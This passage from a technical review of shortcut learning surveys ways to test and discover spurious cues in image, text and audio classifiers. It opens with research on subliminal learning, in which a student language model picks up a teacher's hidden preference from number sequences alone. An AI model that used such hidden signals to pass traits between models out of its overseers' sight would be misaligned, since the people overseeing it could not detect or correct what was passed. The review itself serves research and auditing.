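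In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for a single small training step and found in experiments with small image networks that transfer required the teacher and student to start from the same weights. In language models, the condition is less strict. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students on number sequences from small Pythia models. They counted a transfer as successful if the student gave the teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than did every comparison student whose teacher had no such preference.

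| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer therefore does not require the teacher and student to start from the same model, but transfer through number sequences is usually far weaker when they don't. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead, pairs that started from the same model had no consistent advantage.

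Part of the signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. In Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained, but in OLMo models only 5% to 36% did. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers across responses removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, so the order must matter more in some models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed shift in the model's internal activity that produces the preference.

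The effect is also less reliable than the most striking demonstrations suggest. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer in only one of four models when the teacher's preference came from a prompt. Demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

The numbers contain a hidden pattern, but the student's preference is not a shortcut in the sense of a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation. The student is trained to continue number sequences as the teacher would, and the pattern is a genuine part of how the teacher writes them. The preference appears later, when the student answers number-free questions about animals. A model that recognises cows by grass makes its mistake only when there is grass in the picture, whereas the student shows its preference without any cue in the question because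 training has already changed its weights.

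## How can a suspected shortcut be tested?

Testing whether a classifier recognises cows by the grass requires images of cows without grass or grass without cows. These can be found or made by altering existing images. More photographs from the same source won't show whether the classifier relies on grass, because nearly all the cows in them will stand on grass too. In the example of a thousand photographs, the grass rule even scored higher than the outline rule on a test from the same distribution.

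### Changing only the cue

A counterfactual edit changes the cue in an image and leaves everything else alone. Researchers then count how often the model's answer changes.

Tests that edit pictures also need a control, because editing leaves marks of its own, such as rough edges. The same-class backgrounds in ImageNet-9 are one such control. For compression, a suitable control is to save each picture again at the setting typical of its own class, because compressing a picture twice can leave a trace at any setting.

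*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes a similar control for programs that answer questions about chest X-rays. The test uses 452 cases in which radiologists had drawn a box around the finding. The researchers blacked out the boxed area and counted how many correct "yes" answers changed. For comparison, they blacked out an area of the same size in a far corner, and another at the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest. A program that relies on the finding should change its answer when the boxed area is blacked out, but not when the other areas are.

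Some edits can't be made by covering part of an image with a black rectangle. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues propose using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove or add a suspected shortcut. Their example is a pacemaker, which a classifier might use to detect heart disease. But the generator may have learned the same correlation as the classifier. If it also makes the heart look healthier when it removes the pacemaker, the edit no longer tests the effect of the pacemaker alone. Xiao and colleagues avoided using programs to fill in missing parts of images for this reason, since one might fill a hole in a picture of a flower with an insect.

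An unchanged answer doesn't rule out a shortcut, because other cues can outweigh the one that changed, as they usually did in Alavi's pictures of cats and dogs. Comparing the predicted probabilities before and after the edit can detect smaller effects and shows their direction. If the model uses the background as a shortcut, putting a cow on sand should raise the probability of "camel", whereas a clumsy edit could raise the probability of any class.

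### Keeping only the cue

The opposite approach is to hide everything except the cue. If researchers train a new network on what is left, its accuracy measures how well the cue predicts the label in that dataset, but not whether a network trained on whole images uses the cue.

Erukude, Joshi and Shamir (2024), in *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms*, describe networks trained only on a 20-by-20-pixel corner of each image. On Yale Faces B, a collection of portraits, the corners contained no part of a face, but the network identified the person correctly 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.6% for guessing. On Kvasir, a collection of endoscopy images, accuracy was 30.75%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

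In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) blacked out the centre of chest X-rays, which hid most of the lungs. They trained AlexNet, an early image network, to tell which of four public collections an X-ray came from. The AUC was at least 0.92 for every pair of collections and reached 0.999 for some. One of the four was the usual source of COVID-19 images at the time, so a network could have seemed to detect the disease without using the lungs. Equalising the contrast and cropping the images to similar proportions made little difference. The lowest AUC was still 0.92, although the black square was also smaller in that test.

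Maguolo and Nanni also trained networks to tell the COVID-19 collection from two of the others, then tested them with the remaining one. With most of the lungs hidden, a fair test should give an AUC of about 0.5, so a score well above or below that suggests a problem with the test. They got 0.68 and 0.62 when they tested with two of the collections. With the third, which contains X-rays of children, they got 0.36 to 0.42, probably because the network classified these unfamiliar images as COVID-19.

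A mask that hides an object can also reveal its size or shape. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with black backgrounds, then tested it on backgrounds with a rectangle covering the object. It got about 23% right, compared with 11% for guessing. It had never seen a background in training, so it had probably used the size of the rectangle. Another of their networks got 55.8% right when they blacked out the object along its outline and 34.0% when they blacked out a whole rectangle, so the silhouette may have helped too. *Mask of truth* (2024) shows one way to check for this in X-rays, by enlarging the mask in steps until it also hides the outline of the lungs.

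Unequal classes can also mislead a test, because a network that gives every image the same answer can still score highly. In *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks Analysis*, Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues (2026) trained four networks on small patches from 13 cancer datasets. On one set of skin images, all four networks scored 93.42% with patches from any of the four corners. These sixteen identical scores suggest that the networks gave every patch the same answer, which would score 93.42% if that share of the test images belonged to one class. The researchers repeated some tests with equal classes and still reported high accuracy. But in the repeat on bowel tissue, one network appears to have recognised every patch of one class and none of the other, yet it scored 81.4%. Equal classes would have given 50%, so the test images were probably still unbalanced.

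In *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026) trained four networks on whole images from eight plant datasets and tested them on patches from the corners and the centre. For the four datasets with the highest patch scores, they repeated the test with equal numbers from each class.

| Dataset | Guessing | Whole images | Patches | Patches, equal classes |
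|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWeeds | 11.1% | 68.1% | 51.7% | About the same as guessing |
| WeedCrop | 50% | 92.2% | 91.1% | Above guessing for two of the four networks |
| OpenSprayer | 50% | 93.4% | 70.2% | Above guessing for all four |
| Cassava | 20% | 71.3% | 33.6% | Clearly above guessing for one |

DeepWeeds has nine classes. If 52% of the images had the same label, a network that gave every patch that label would score about 52%. It would recognise all of one class and none of the other eight, averaging 11.1% per class, which is close to the networks' actual average. In a cue-only test, a network therefore has to beat the score from always giving the most common label, not just the score from random guessing. The result on OpenSprayer meets this stricter standard, although its patches may still contain parts of the plants.

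These networks were not trained on patches, so a low score is hard to interpret. A network might rely on the soil in a whole photograph but fail to recognise it in a tiny patch enlarged to fill the frame.

### Comparing groups

Researchers can often test a cue without editing any images. They split the images by whether the cue and the label agree, then compare the model's accuracy on each group. Worst-group accuracy comes from the same comparison. The groups where the cue and the label disagree tend to be small, which makes the comparison difficult.

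If a model gets a proportion p of n images right, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 25 images of cows on sand and an accuracy of 60%, this is 1.96 × √(0.24/25), or about 19 percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anything from 41% to 79%. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

The margin of error for a gap between two groups is even larger. Suppose the model correctly classifies 80% of 475 cows on grass and 60% of 25 cows on sand. The gap is 20 points, with a margin of 19.5 points, so the data barely rule out a gap of zero. If the accuracies were 70% and 60%, ruling out zero would take about 110 cows on sand. Many reported gaps involve groups with fewer than 110 images, such as the 50 cartons in ImageNet's validation set.

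The formula is also unreliable for small groups. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) reports simulations in which simple intervals of this type were too narrow. In the extreme case, if a model gets all 25 cows on sand wrong, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the model's accuracy were known exactly. Wilson's method, a standard correction, gives an accuracy range of 0% to 13%.

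Picking out the worst of several groups exaggerates the accuracy gap. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of four groups of 25 images, the best and worst measured accuracies will still differ by about 16 percentage points on average. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) therefore tests each gap against the gaps that chance would produce. It also warns that a gap too small to be statistically significant is not evidence that the model is equally accurate across groups.

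Testing with edits takes fewer images than comparing separate groups of photographs, because each photograph is compared with its own edited version. Suppose an edit to 200 photographs turns 30 right answers into wrong ones and 10 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy falls by 10 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. If the same fall, from 80% to 70%, came from two separate groups of 200 photographs, the margin of error would be more than 8 points.

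Even a large gap that isn't due to chance may have nothing to do with the cue. Photographs of cows on sand could be harder to classify because of glare or distance. Comparing all four groups helps tell these explanations apart, as in this invented example.

| Group | Accuracy if the model uses the ground | Accuracy if sand makes any animal harder to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 95% | 95% |
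| Cow on sand | 60% | 60% |
| Camel on sand | 95% | 60% |
| Camel on grass | 60% | 95% |

This check fails if only the cows on sand are harder to recognize, perhaps because people photograph them from further away. The uncommon photographs in CounterAnimal seem to have a similar problem. In such cases, editing the same photographs or asking people to classify them with the background removed would be more informative than comparing groups.

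### Present or used?

A linear probe can detect information that a network doesn't use for its answers, as Glocker and colleagues pointed out in the case of race. Testing whether the network uses it requires changing or removing the information and measuring the effect on the answers.

Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, did this for a network that detects Parkinson's disease in brain scans, using scans of 835 people from nine sites. They trained a generative model to estimate what the network's last inner layer would contain without the influence of a given attribute, rather than editing the scans themselves. Removing the site's influence lowered the AUC from 0.74 to 0.65, while removing the influence of the patient's sex changed it by only 0.004. The network evidently relied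 on the site but hardly on sex. This conclusion depends on the generative model, which might also have removed some signs of disease that were mixed up with those of the site.

### ICON decomposition

Researchers who audit a medical model often have a list of suspected shortcuts, such as age, sex, income and scanner settings. They commonly train one probe for each and rank the results. In August 2026, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues argued in *ICON decomposition* that this screening produces false alarms because the suspected variables correlate with one another and with the outcome. If a model uses sex and men in the test data earn more, a probe will detect income too, even if the model doesn't use it.

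Their method considers all the suspects together and estimates how much of the variation in a layer each one explains:

1. Collect a few hundred images that were not used in training. For each one, record every suspected attribute, the outcome and the layer's output.
2. Find the weighted mix of attributes that varies most closely with some weighted mix of the layer's numbers. The outcome counts as one of the attributes.
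3. Subtract this shared pattern and look for the next one. Stop when a new pattern adds less than 1% to the association found.
4. Divide the variation that each pattern explains among the attributes, starting with the one that has the largest weight. Each later attribute gets credit only for what the earlier ones left unexplained.
5. Add up each attribute's credit, and report the rest of the variation as unexplained.

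For example, suppose sex alone explains 50% of a pattern, income alone explains 20%, and the two together explain 51%. If sex has the larger weight, it is credited with 50% and income with only the 1% it adds. Separate tests would make income look important because it explains 20% on its own.

Rane and colleagues trained a network on skin images that didn't contain a particular artefact, the round frame of a microscope lens, then audited it on images where the frame was increasingly correlated with melanoma. ICON assigned the frame less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, while the linear probe assigned it up to 12%. When they trained networks on images with the frame, its importance at the output rose to 43% as it became more common in melanoma images. The early layers contained information about the frame in both kinds of network, but only the networks that had learned the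 shortcut retained it through to the output.

ICON also performed well on simulated images for which the researchers knew the right answer. In the network's last inner layer, its error was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for partial R², the best of seven alternatives. Partial R² is an older statistical measure of how much less variation the attributes explain when one of them is left out. At the network's final output, it did slightly better than ICON (0.14 against 0.15). Linear probes did worse than partial R² in the last inner layer, but this was partly because the right answers were given as shares of variation, which probe scores don't measure.

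Two tests on brain scans are closer to real use. One network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON identified sex as the main influence on the network's output. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on a subset of people in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%. This supports ICON's result, though training on fewer people could explain part of the fall.

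The other network estimated people's age from their scans. Probes ranked employment status and sex highly, but ICON attributed about 77% of the variation in the output to age itself and under 1% to a few other attributes together. About 22% remained unexplained. The researchers tested six of the attributes using people with unusual values for them, and the network's average error changed by at most 0.069 years. But a more sensitive statistical test found small effects for three attributes, the same three that ICON had ranked highest after age.

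Assigning shared variation to the strongest attribute reduces false alarms, but it could also hide a real shortcut. If a scanner's trace closely follows the disease in the audit data, the method may attribute both to the disease. The audit therefore needs enough cases where one appears without the other. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss information that a layer represents nonlinearly and can't identify an attribute that nobody listed. They recommend following it with targeted tests.

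### When nobody can see the cue

If a cue is a faint trace of a camera or of compression, nobody can check by eye which images contain it or whether an edit has removed it. Records and measurements have to take the place of looking:

1. Gather what the files and records reveal about each image, such as its format, size, compression settings, camera or scanner, hospital and date. Treat missing entries as a category, because one source may strip them out.
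2. Tabulate each item against the labels, both overall and class by class. Shuffle the labels and repeat the calculation to find out how strong a link chance alone would produce.
3. Reprocess all the images identically, with the same size, colour format and compression. Start from uncompressed originals if they exist, to avoid compressing some images twice.
4. Check whether the trace has gone. Train a network to identify the original setting from the reprocessed images of a single class, so that differences between classes can't help it. If it does better than always naming the most common setting, it may still be detecting the trace.
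5. Retrain the classifier on the reprocessed images, several times with different random starting weights. As a control, train others on images that have lost a similar amount of detail but kept the link. For example, if the reprocessed images have a JPEG quality of 85, save the control's cows at 80 and its camels at 90.
6. Test both sets of classifiers on images where the setting matches the label as it does in the control's training data, then on the same images with the settings swapped.

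The swap in the last step resembles the shared-processing test of Ramos and colleagues. The next table compares the controls with the classifiers trained on identically processed images.

| Accuracy when setting and label match | Accuracy when the settings are swapped | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Higher | The controls learned to use the trace |
| Lower | Lower | Reprocessing removed more useful detail than the control did |
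| About the same | About the same | Little reliance on this trace, or too few images to detect it |

The first result shows that the trace can become a shortcut in this dataset. Researchers can test whether the original classifier already uses it by applying the same swap to that classifier's test images. As a control, they can recompress each class's images at that class's usual setting.

Reprocessing may fail to remove the trace, as it did with the scanner images of Bender and colleagues. Researchers can then balance the labels within each setting and retrain, as Rane and colleagues did with sex. They can also scan a small group of people on both machines within a short time. The person and the disease are the same in both scans, so if scans from one machine consistently get higher scores, the cause must be the machine or the way staff use it.

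## How can an unsuspected shortcut be found?

Editing out a cue or comparing groups of images works only if somebody already suspects the cue. When nobody does, other methods can list candidates from a trained model or from the data alone. With most of these methods, a person then decides whether each candidate is relevant to the task.

### Sorting heat maps

A heat map marks the parts of an image that influenced a model's answer. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's score for a class among the pixels. The method works backwards through the model, one layer at a time. Each unit passes its share of the score to the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. If a unit with a share of 6 received contributions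 of 2 and 1, it passes back 4 and 2. The total stays the same in every layer, so the pixels' shares add up to the original score.

They compared a neural network with an older type of classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well, but the maps highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network and the lower left corner for the older classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag in that corner naming the source of the photograph. Cutting out the tag made the older classifier much less confident that the picture showed a horse, but hardly affected the neural network. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

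Inspecting maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to sort them:

1. Make a heat map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, then look for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.
4. Estimate the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. If there were four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero, so a jump after the fourth eigenvalue suggests four groups.
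5. Look at a few maps from each group.

The horse pictures fell into four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding scenery, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide pictures. The tag probably formed two groups because its position depends on the picture's shape.

SpRAy also found a cue that the neural network used and people had missed. The network needs square inputs, so the researchers had padded the edges of the photographs. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. This is better evidence that sorting the heat maps helps than the horse tags are, because the researchers had already looked through the maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the cue.

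### Searching a network's features

Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi looked for spurious features inside the network itself:

1. Take an adversarially trained network, because people tend to find its internal features easier to interpret.
2. For each class, pick the five features in the last inner layer that best predict the class.
3. Show online workers the five images that activate a feature most, with heat maps and with copies altered to exaggerate the feature.
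4. Ask five workers whether the feature belongs to the main object, a separate object or the background. If at least three choose one of the last two, count it as spurious.

They did this for 232 ImageNet classes, and *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* extended it to all 1,000. Workers judged 630 of the 5,000 combinations of class and feature to be spurious. At least one feature was spurious for 357 classes, and all five features were spurious for 15. Workers had to judge each feature separately for each class because its role could differ. One feature, which probably responds to mountains, was spurious for Alpine ibexes, marmots and skis but core for valleys and volcanoes.

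These figures depend on whether people can recognise a feature from a few pictures. In a follow-up check, workers looked at more images and found that the heat maps still highlighted the same thing for 96.5% of core features but only 86.8% of spurious ones. The choice of network is a bigger limitation for faint cues. Adversarial training discourages a network from using non-robust features, so a search of its features will probably miss them, even if an ordinary network relies on them.

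*From What to How* describes a search of CLIP that looks for features with an unexpectedly large influence:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each image's representation as a sum of a few components from a large collection. Here the collection has 30,000 components, and each image uses at most 64.
2. Estimate how much each component contributes to the match between an image and a class name, by multiplying the component's strength by the slope of the match score.
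3. Record each component's usual contribution in training images of that class.
4. Find images of other things that CLIP confidently matches to the class name. Flag any component whose contribution is more than three standard deviations above its usual value.
5. Look at the images that activate the flagged components most.

If a component usually contributes 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a contribution of 4% is four standard deviations above normal and gets flagged.

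The search found more than 220 failure cases of four types, only one of which involved spurious visual correlations. The others came from ambiguous class names such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine, from compound names such as "Egyptian cat", or from writing in the picture. To test how well CLIP handles spurious correlations, the researchers added 50 spurious cues that *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus et al., 2023) had already identified in ImageNet.

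The researchers also examined a melanoma classifier built on a version of CLIP for skin images. Two of the most influential components for "not melanoma" responded to a red or pink tint in the background. Adding red to the test images lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other images from 68.1% to 82.8%. These opposite changes are strong evidence of a shortcut.

Most of CLIP's components had no clear meaning, although the influential ones tended to be clearer. The method also names the components with another CLIP-style model, which may have learned some of the same spurious correlations.

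### Grouping the mistakes

Another approach is to collect a model's errors and look for what they have in common. *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) mentions Domino, a method that groups errors using representations shared by images and text, then describes each group in words. In the thousand photographs of cows and camels, the grass rule makes 50 errors. Grouping them should separate the cows on sand from the camels on grass, and the descriptions would make the shortcut fairly obvious.

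Like worst-group accuracy, this method needs photographs in which the cue is misleading. Faint cues are also hard to describe. Vision-language encoders can retain much information about compression, so errors might well fall into groups by JPEG setting, but the written description of a group would probably mention something else its pictures shared.

### Generating images that reveal the cue

Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, look for cues in the dataset without examining a classifier. A variational autoencoder compresses each image to a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the image from them. Ideally, each number controls one property, such as brightness or the size of the object. The method has four steps:

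1. Train the autoencoder on the dataset, with 10 or 32 numbers per image.
2. Rank the numbers by how much their distributions differ between classes, and by how much weight a simple classifier gives them.
3. Take a high-ranking number, vary it from its lowest to its highest value while keeping the others fixed, and rebuild the image each time.
4. Ask a person what changes in the rebuilt images and whether it should matter for the task.

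They tried this on six datasets, including one of lemons sorted by quality. Varying one number made the lemon appear closer or further away. Close-ups were more common among the bad lemons, a correlation that apparently nobody had reported before. In a COVID-19 collection, they found that infected patients appeared closer to the scanner. The spurious property ranked in the top three on both measures in every dataset, so a person would have had few candidates to check. But five of the six shortcuts were already known, which makes them easier to recognise in a series of blurry pictures.

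The method can reveal properties that have no particular location in an image. For celebrity faces, heat maps highlighted the hair, forehead and eyes, which all seem reasonable for judging hair colour. Varying one of the autoencoder's numbers changed the apparent gender, which made the correlation between gender and hair colour much easier to see. However, changing one number can alter several properties at once, as in the COVID-19 images, where the appearance of the lungs changed along with the patient's position. Faint traces are also likely to disappear when the autoencoder reduces a picture to 32 numbers.

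In a counterfactual explanation, a generator changes an image just enough to reverse the classifier's answer, and a person looks at what changed. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) gives the example of a classifier for smiling faces that had learned to use the strength of a watermark. To change the answer from "not smiling" to "smiling", the generator sometimes made the watermark bolder without changing the mouth.

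Such an image can also help correct the classifier. It still shows a face that isn't smiling, so it can go back into the training data with that label. Delzer and Bender tested this on nine versions of five datasets. It gave the highest average accuracy across groups in six of the nine, and in one version of the smiling task it raised that average from 51.3% to 79.6%. It made no difference in one version of a cancer dataset. A network trained on balanced data judged the images instead of a person, so the results may be optimistic. The researchers had to know the cue to balance that data.

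The generator's changes have to be realistic and large enough for a person to notice. Otherwise, the easiest way to reverse the answer would often be an adversarial change. The method therefore excludes by design the kind of change that could reveal a faint cue.

### Auditing the data before training

A dataset often comes with records about each image, such as the patient's age or the year of the scan. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, screen these records with a tool called G-AUDIT, which they developed at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. It gives each attribute two scores:

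- Utility measures how much information the attribute gives about the label. For the cow and camel photographs, knowing the ground provides about 0.71 of the 1 bit of information needed to name the animal.
- Detectability measures how well a model can infer the attribute from the image itself.

An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high. Utility, much like Cramér's V, measures the link between an attribute and the label, but that link is harmless if the image contains no trace of the attribute. The next table gives the scores for ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images that the researchers divided into malignant and benign.

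| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year, height and width are the most suspicious, probably because they indicate which camera or clinic an image came from. The researchers had already resized and cropped all the images to the same dimensions, so the pixels must still contain traces of the original size, or of something associated with it, that people would be unlikely to find by looking.

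To estimate how much damage an attribute with a utility of 0.05 could do, Drenkow and colleagues planted an artificial attribute with that utility and made it easy to detect. In the worst case, relying on it lowered the AUC by about 0.2. The experiment doesn't show that any particular classifier uses image size.

*Data AUDIT* (2023), which describes an earlier version of the tool, reports that the two scores reliably identified nearly imperceptible artefacts across hundreds of trained models. G-AUDIT also works on text and patient records. In medical notes checked for stigmatising language, the clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. In records of 34,386 intensive-care patients, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as no temperature reading. For the skin images, however, the researchers excluded every image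 with a missing attribute, which could hide a shortcut if one clinic often left fields blank.

G-AUDIT can score only attributes that somebody recorded. The Jerusalem Post's August 2026 article *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a skin-cancer model that gave 40% more false alarms when doctors had drawn markings on the skin. The ISIC audit included no attribute for such markings, so G-AUDIT could have detected them only through a recorded attribute associated with them, such as the year or the image size.

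### Asking language models for candidates

A language model can suggest cues that no file records. *UNMASK* applies this idea to text classifiers:

1. Give a language model batches of training examples without their labels, and ask for surface patterns that have no logical bearing on the task. It must write each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. Run the code on the data. Keep the patterns that correlate with a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
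3. Find examples that contain the pattern but have a different label. Keep the pattern if the classifier wrongly predicts the associated label more often on these than on examples without the pattern.
4. Have a language model rewrite examples to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and have a second language model check the result.
5. Measure how much the rewriting lowers the predicted probability of the associated label.

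On MultiNLI, the search produced ten patterns, including known ones such as word overlap and negation. The last step confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining. One pattern failed this step for both models, although it multiplied the odds of a contradiction by about ten. In that pattern, the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no".

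For film reviews, the search also found words that correlated strongly with the label, but none of the 13 it could test passed the last step. The researchers expected this, since words of praise are part of what the task measures. But the result is weak evidence that the method avoids false alarms, because if a rewrite replaces one word of praise with another, even a classifier that only counts such words should give about the same answer.

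The patterns were more useful on CivilComments, a collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. BERT's worst-group accuracy was 59.0% after ordinary training. Retraining its last layer, with groups balanced using the automatically found patterns, raised this to 71.8%, compared with a published 70.1% for hand-labelled groups. The search found six of the eight identity groups in those labels but missed "male" and "female".

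*UNMASK* can't find cues that are hard to express as code, such as topic or writing style. A rewrite can also change more than the intended pattern, and the method often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect may overstate any one pattern's importance.

In September 2026, Bolaños and colleagues presented a method for finding shortcuts in sound recordings. They divide a recording into pieces a tenth of a second long and silence different combinations to find which pieces most affect the classifier's output. They keep only the most important 10% and have six audio-language models describe it. Another language model then extracts the recurring concepts for each class, and a concept counts only if at least three of the six models produced it.

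To test this, they trained five classifiers on recordings in which the target sound always occurred with a second sound, and five on recordings without the second sound.

| Target and extra sound | Accuracy with the extra sound | Accuracy without it | Concept that the method reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | Laughter |
| Car and male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | Male speech |
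| Liquid and female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | Speaking |
| Bird and wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog and clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | None related to clocks |

Accuracy here is the average of the accuracy on the target class and the accuracy on everything else. Removing the extra sound lowered it significantly in the first four cases, so those four classifiers had learned shortcuts, and the method identified three of them. It also correctly reported no clock in the remaining case, where the classifier had apparently not learned to use one.

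The term "continuous sound" might help a careful listener identify the wind, but only after listening to the clips again. The method also reported "explosion" for an applause classifier trained without laughter, probably because dense clapping can sound like an explosion. Someone who didn't know how the researchers had built the data would have trouble telling this mistake from a real shortcut.

### How much do these methods miss?

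Planting cues in images lets researchers measure what a method misses. In *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts*, Müller, Burgert and colleagues (2023) added four cues: specks of dust, a slight colour shift ("hue"), a distortion near the border ("lens") and a faint colour pattern like that of a faulty sensor. Each cue matched the label in training. On chest X-rays, training with any one of them cut accuracy on clean test images from 93.7% to between 33% and 36%, about the same as guessing among three classes.

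They then compared heat maps from networks trained with a cue to heat maps from networks trained on clean images. The numbers below measure how much the maps differ. The "No cue" column gives the difference between maps from two networks both trained on clean images, which shows how much maps vary even without a cue.

| Heat-map tool | No cue | Dust | Hue | Lens | Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
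| SmoothGrad | 7.5 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| Saliency maps | 9.7 | 11.7 | 10.8 | 10.5 | 11.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 24.8 | 24.4 | 24.9 | 25.0 | 40.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

The sensor pattern stood out with three of the four tools, although people could hardly see it in the images. Hue and lens barely changed the maps. According to the paper's abstract, even simple shortcuts are difficult to detect, which fits the results for hue and lens. The paper concludes that these tools can indicate shortcuts, which fits the results for the sensor pattern.

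Even the sensor result overstates how easily someone could find an unknown cue, because the comparison requires a network trained on the same task without the cue. Anyone who had such a network would already have clean data. With only one set of maps, a person would have to notice that something looks wrong. The SmoothGrad maps for the sensor pattern contained a kind of checkerboard, which might attract attention, but a colour shift affects the whole image and leaves no obvious mark on a map.

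Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could sort images by a cue well enough to help correct a model. In most of their datasets, the training set had 800 images, and each group in which the cue was misleading had only eight. For four of the nine dataset versions, they couldn't get usable groups. These included both versions of a hair-colour task in which the cue was gender, probably because gender shows up in many small features of a face. Some of the others needed extensive tuning. The researchers tried different layers, settings and clustering methods, and they knew which cue they were looking for. They doubt that someone who didn't know the cue could have got the same results.

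Imperfect groups also make it harder to correct the model. On images of ovarian follicles, where the cue was the follicle's size, retraining the last layer raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7% with the true groups but only to 76.1% with SpRAy's. With some other combinations of method and dataset, SpRAy's groups worked better than the true ones. Delzer and Bender attribute these reversals mainly to validation sets with only two images in each of the smallest groups, which made it hard to choose the best version of a model.

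Detection methods can also report shortcuts that don't exist. *SHORTKIT-ML* compares 12 ways of detecting shortcuts in the representations of medical encoders. Three of them reported a shortcut in artificial data that contained none. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed these false alarms, but it would also have missed a weak planted shortcut, which only five methods detected.

The table below compares the methods. The frequency search by Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio also does not require anyone to name a cue. It can find patterns people cannot see, but only those that a small set of frequencies can capture.

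| Method | What it needs | What it has found | What it tends to miss | Can it reach cues people cannot see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted heat maps | A trained model and many images | Horse tags, aeroplane padding | Rare cues and cues spread over the whole image | Partly: maps can react to a faint cue without identifying it |
| Features of a robust network | An adversarially trained network and people to judge its features | 630 spurious combinations of class and feature in ImageNet | Patterns that adversarial training suppresses | Unlikely |
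| Components of CLIP | A sparse autoencoder and labelled images | Ambiguous names, writing, red tints | Components with no clear meaning | Possibly, but people may not recognise them |
| Grouped errors | Labelled images, including some where the cue misleads | Groups of similar mistakes | Cues that never mislead in the available data | Possibly, but the description is unlikely to name them |
| Variational autoencoder | Labelled images and a person to judge the changes | Zoom level of lemons, position of patients | Details lost when the image is rebuilt | Unlikely |
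| Images edited to reverse the answer | A classifier, an image generator and an expert | Strength of a watermark | Changes too small for the expert to notice | No |
| G-AUDIT | Records about each example | Image size and year of collection | Anything unrelated to the records | Yes, if a recorded attribute is associated with the cue |
| *UNMASK* | Labelled texts, a classifier and language models | Word overlap, negation | Topic, style and other cues that are hard to write as code | Yes, if the cue shows up only when someone counts many texts |
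| Descriptions of sounds | A classifier, recordings and audio-language models | Laughter, speech | Sounds that the models describe vaguely or wrongly | Unlikely, since the models have to put the cue into words |
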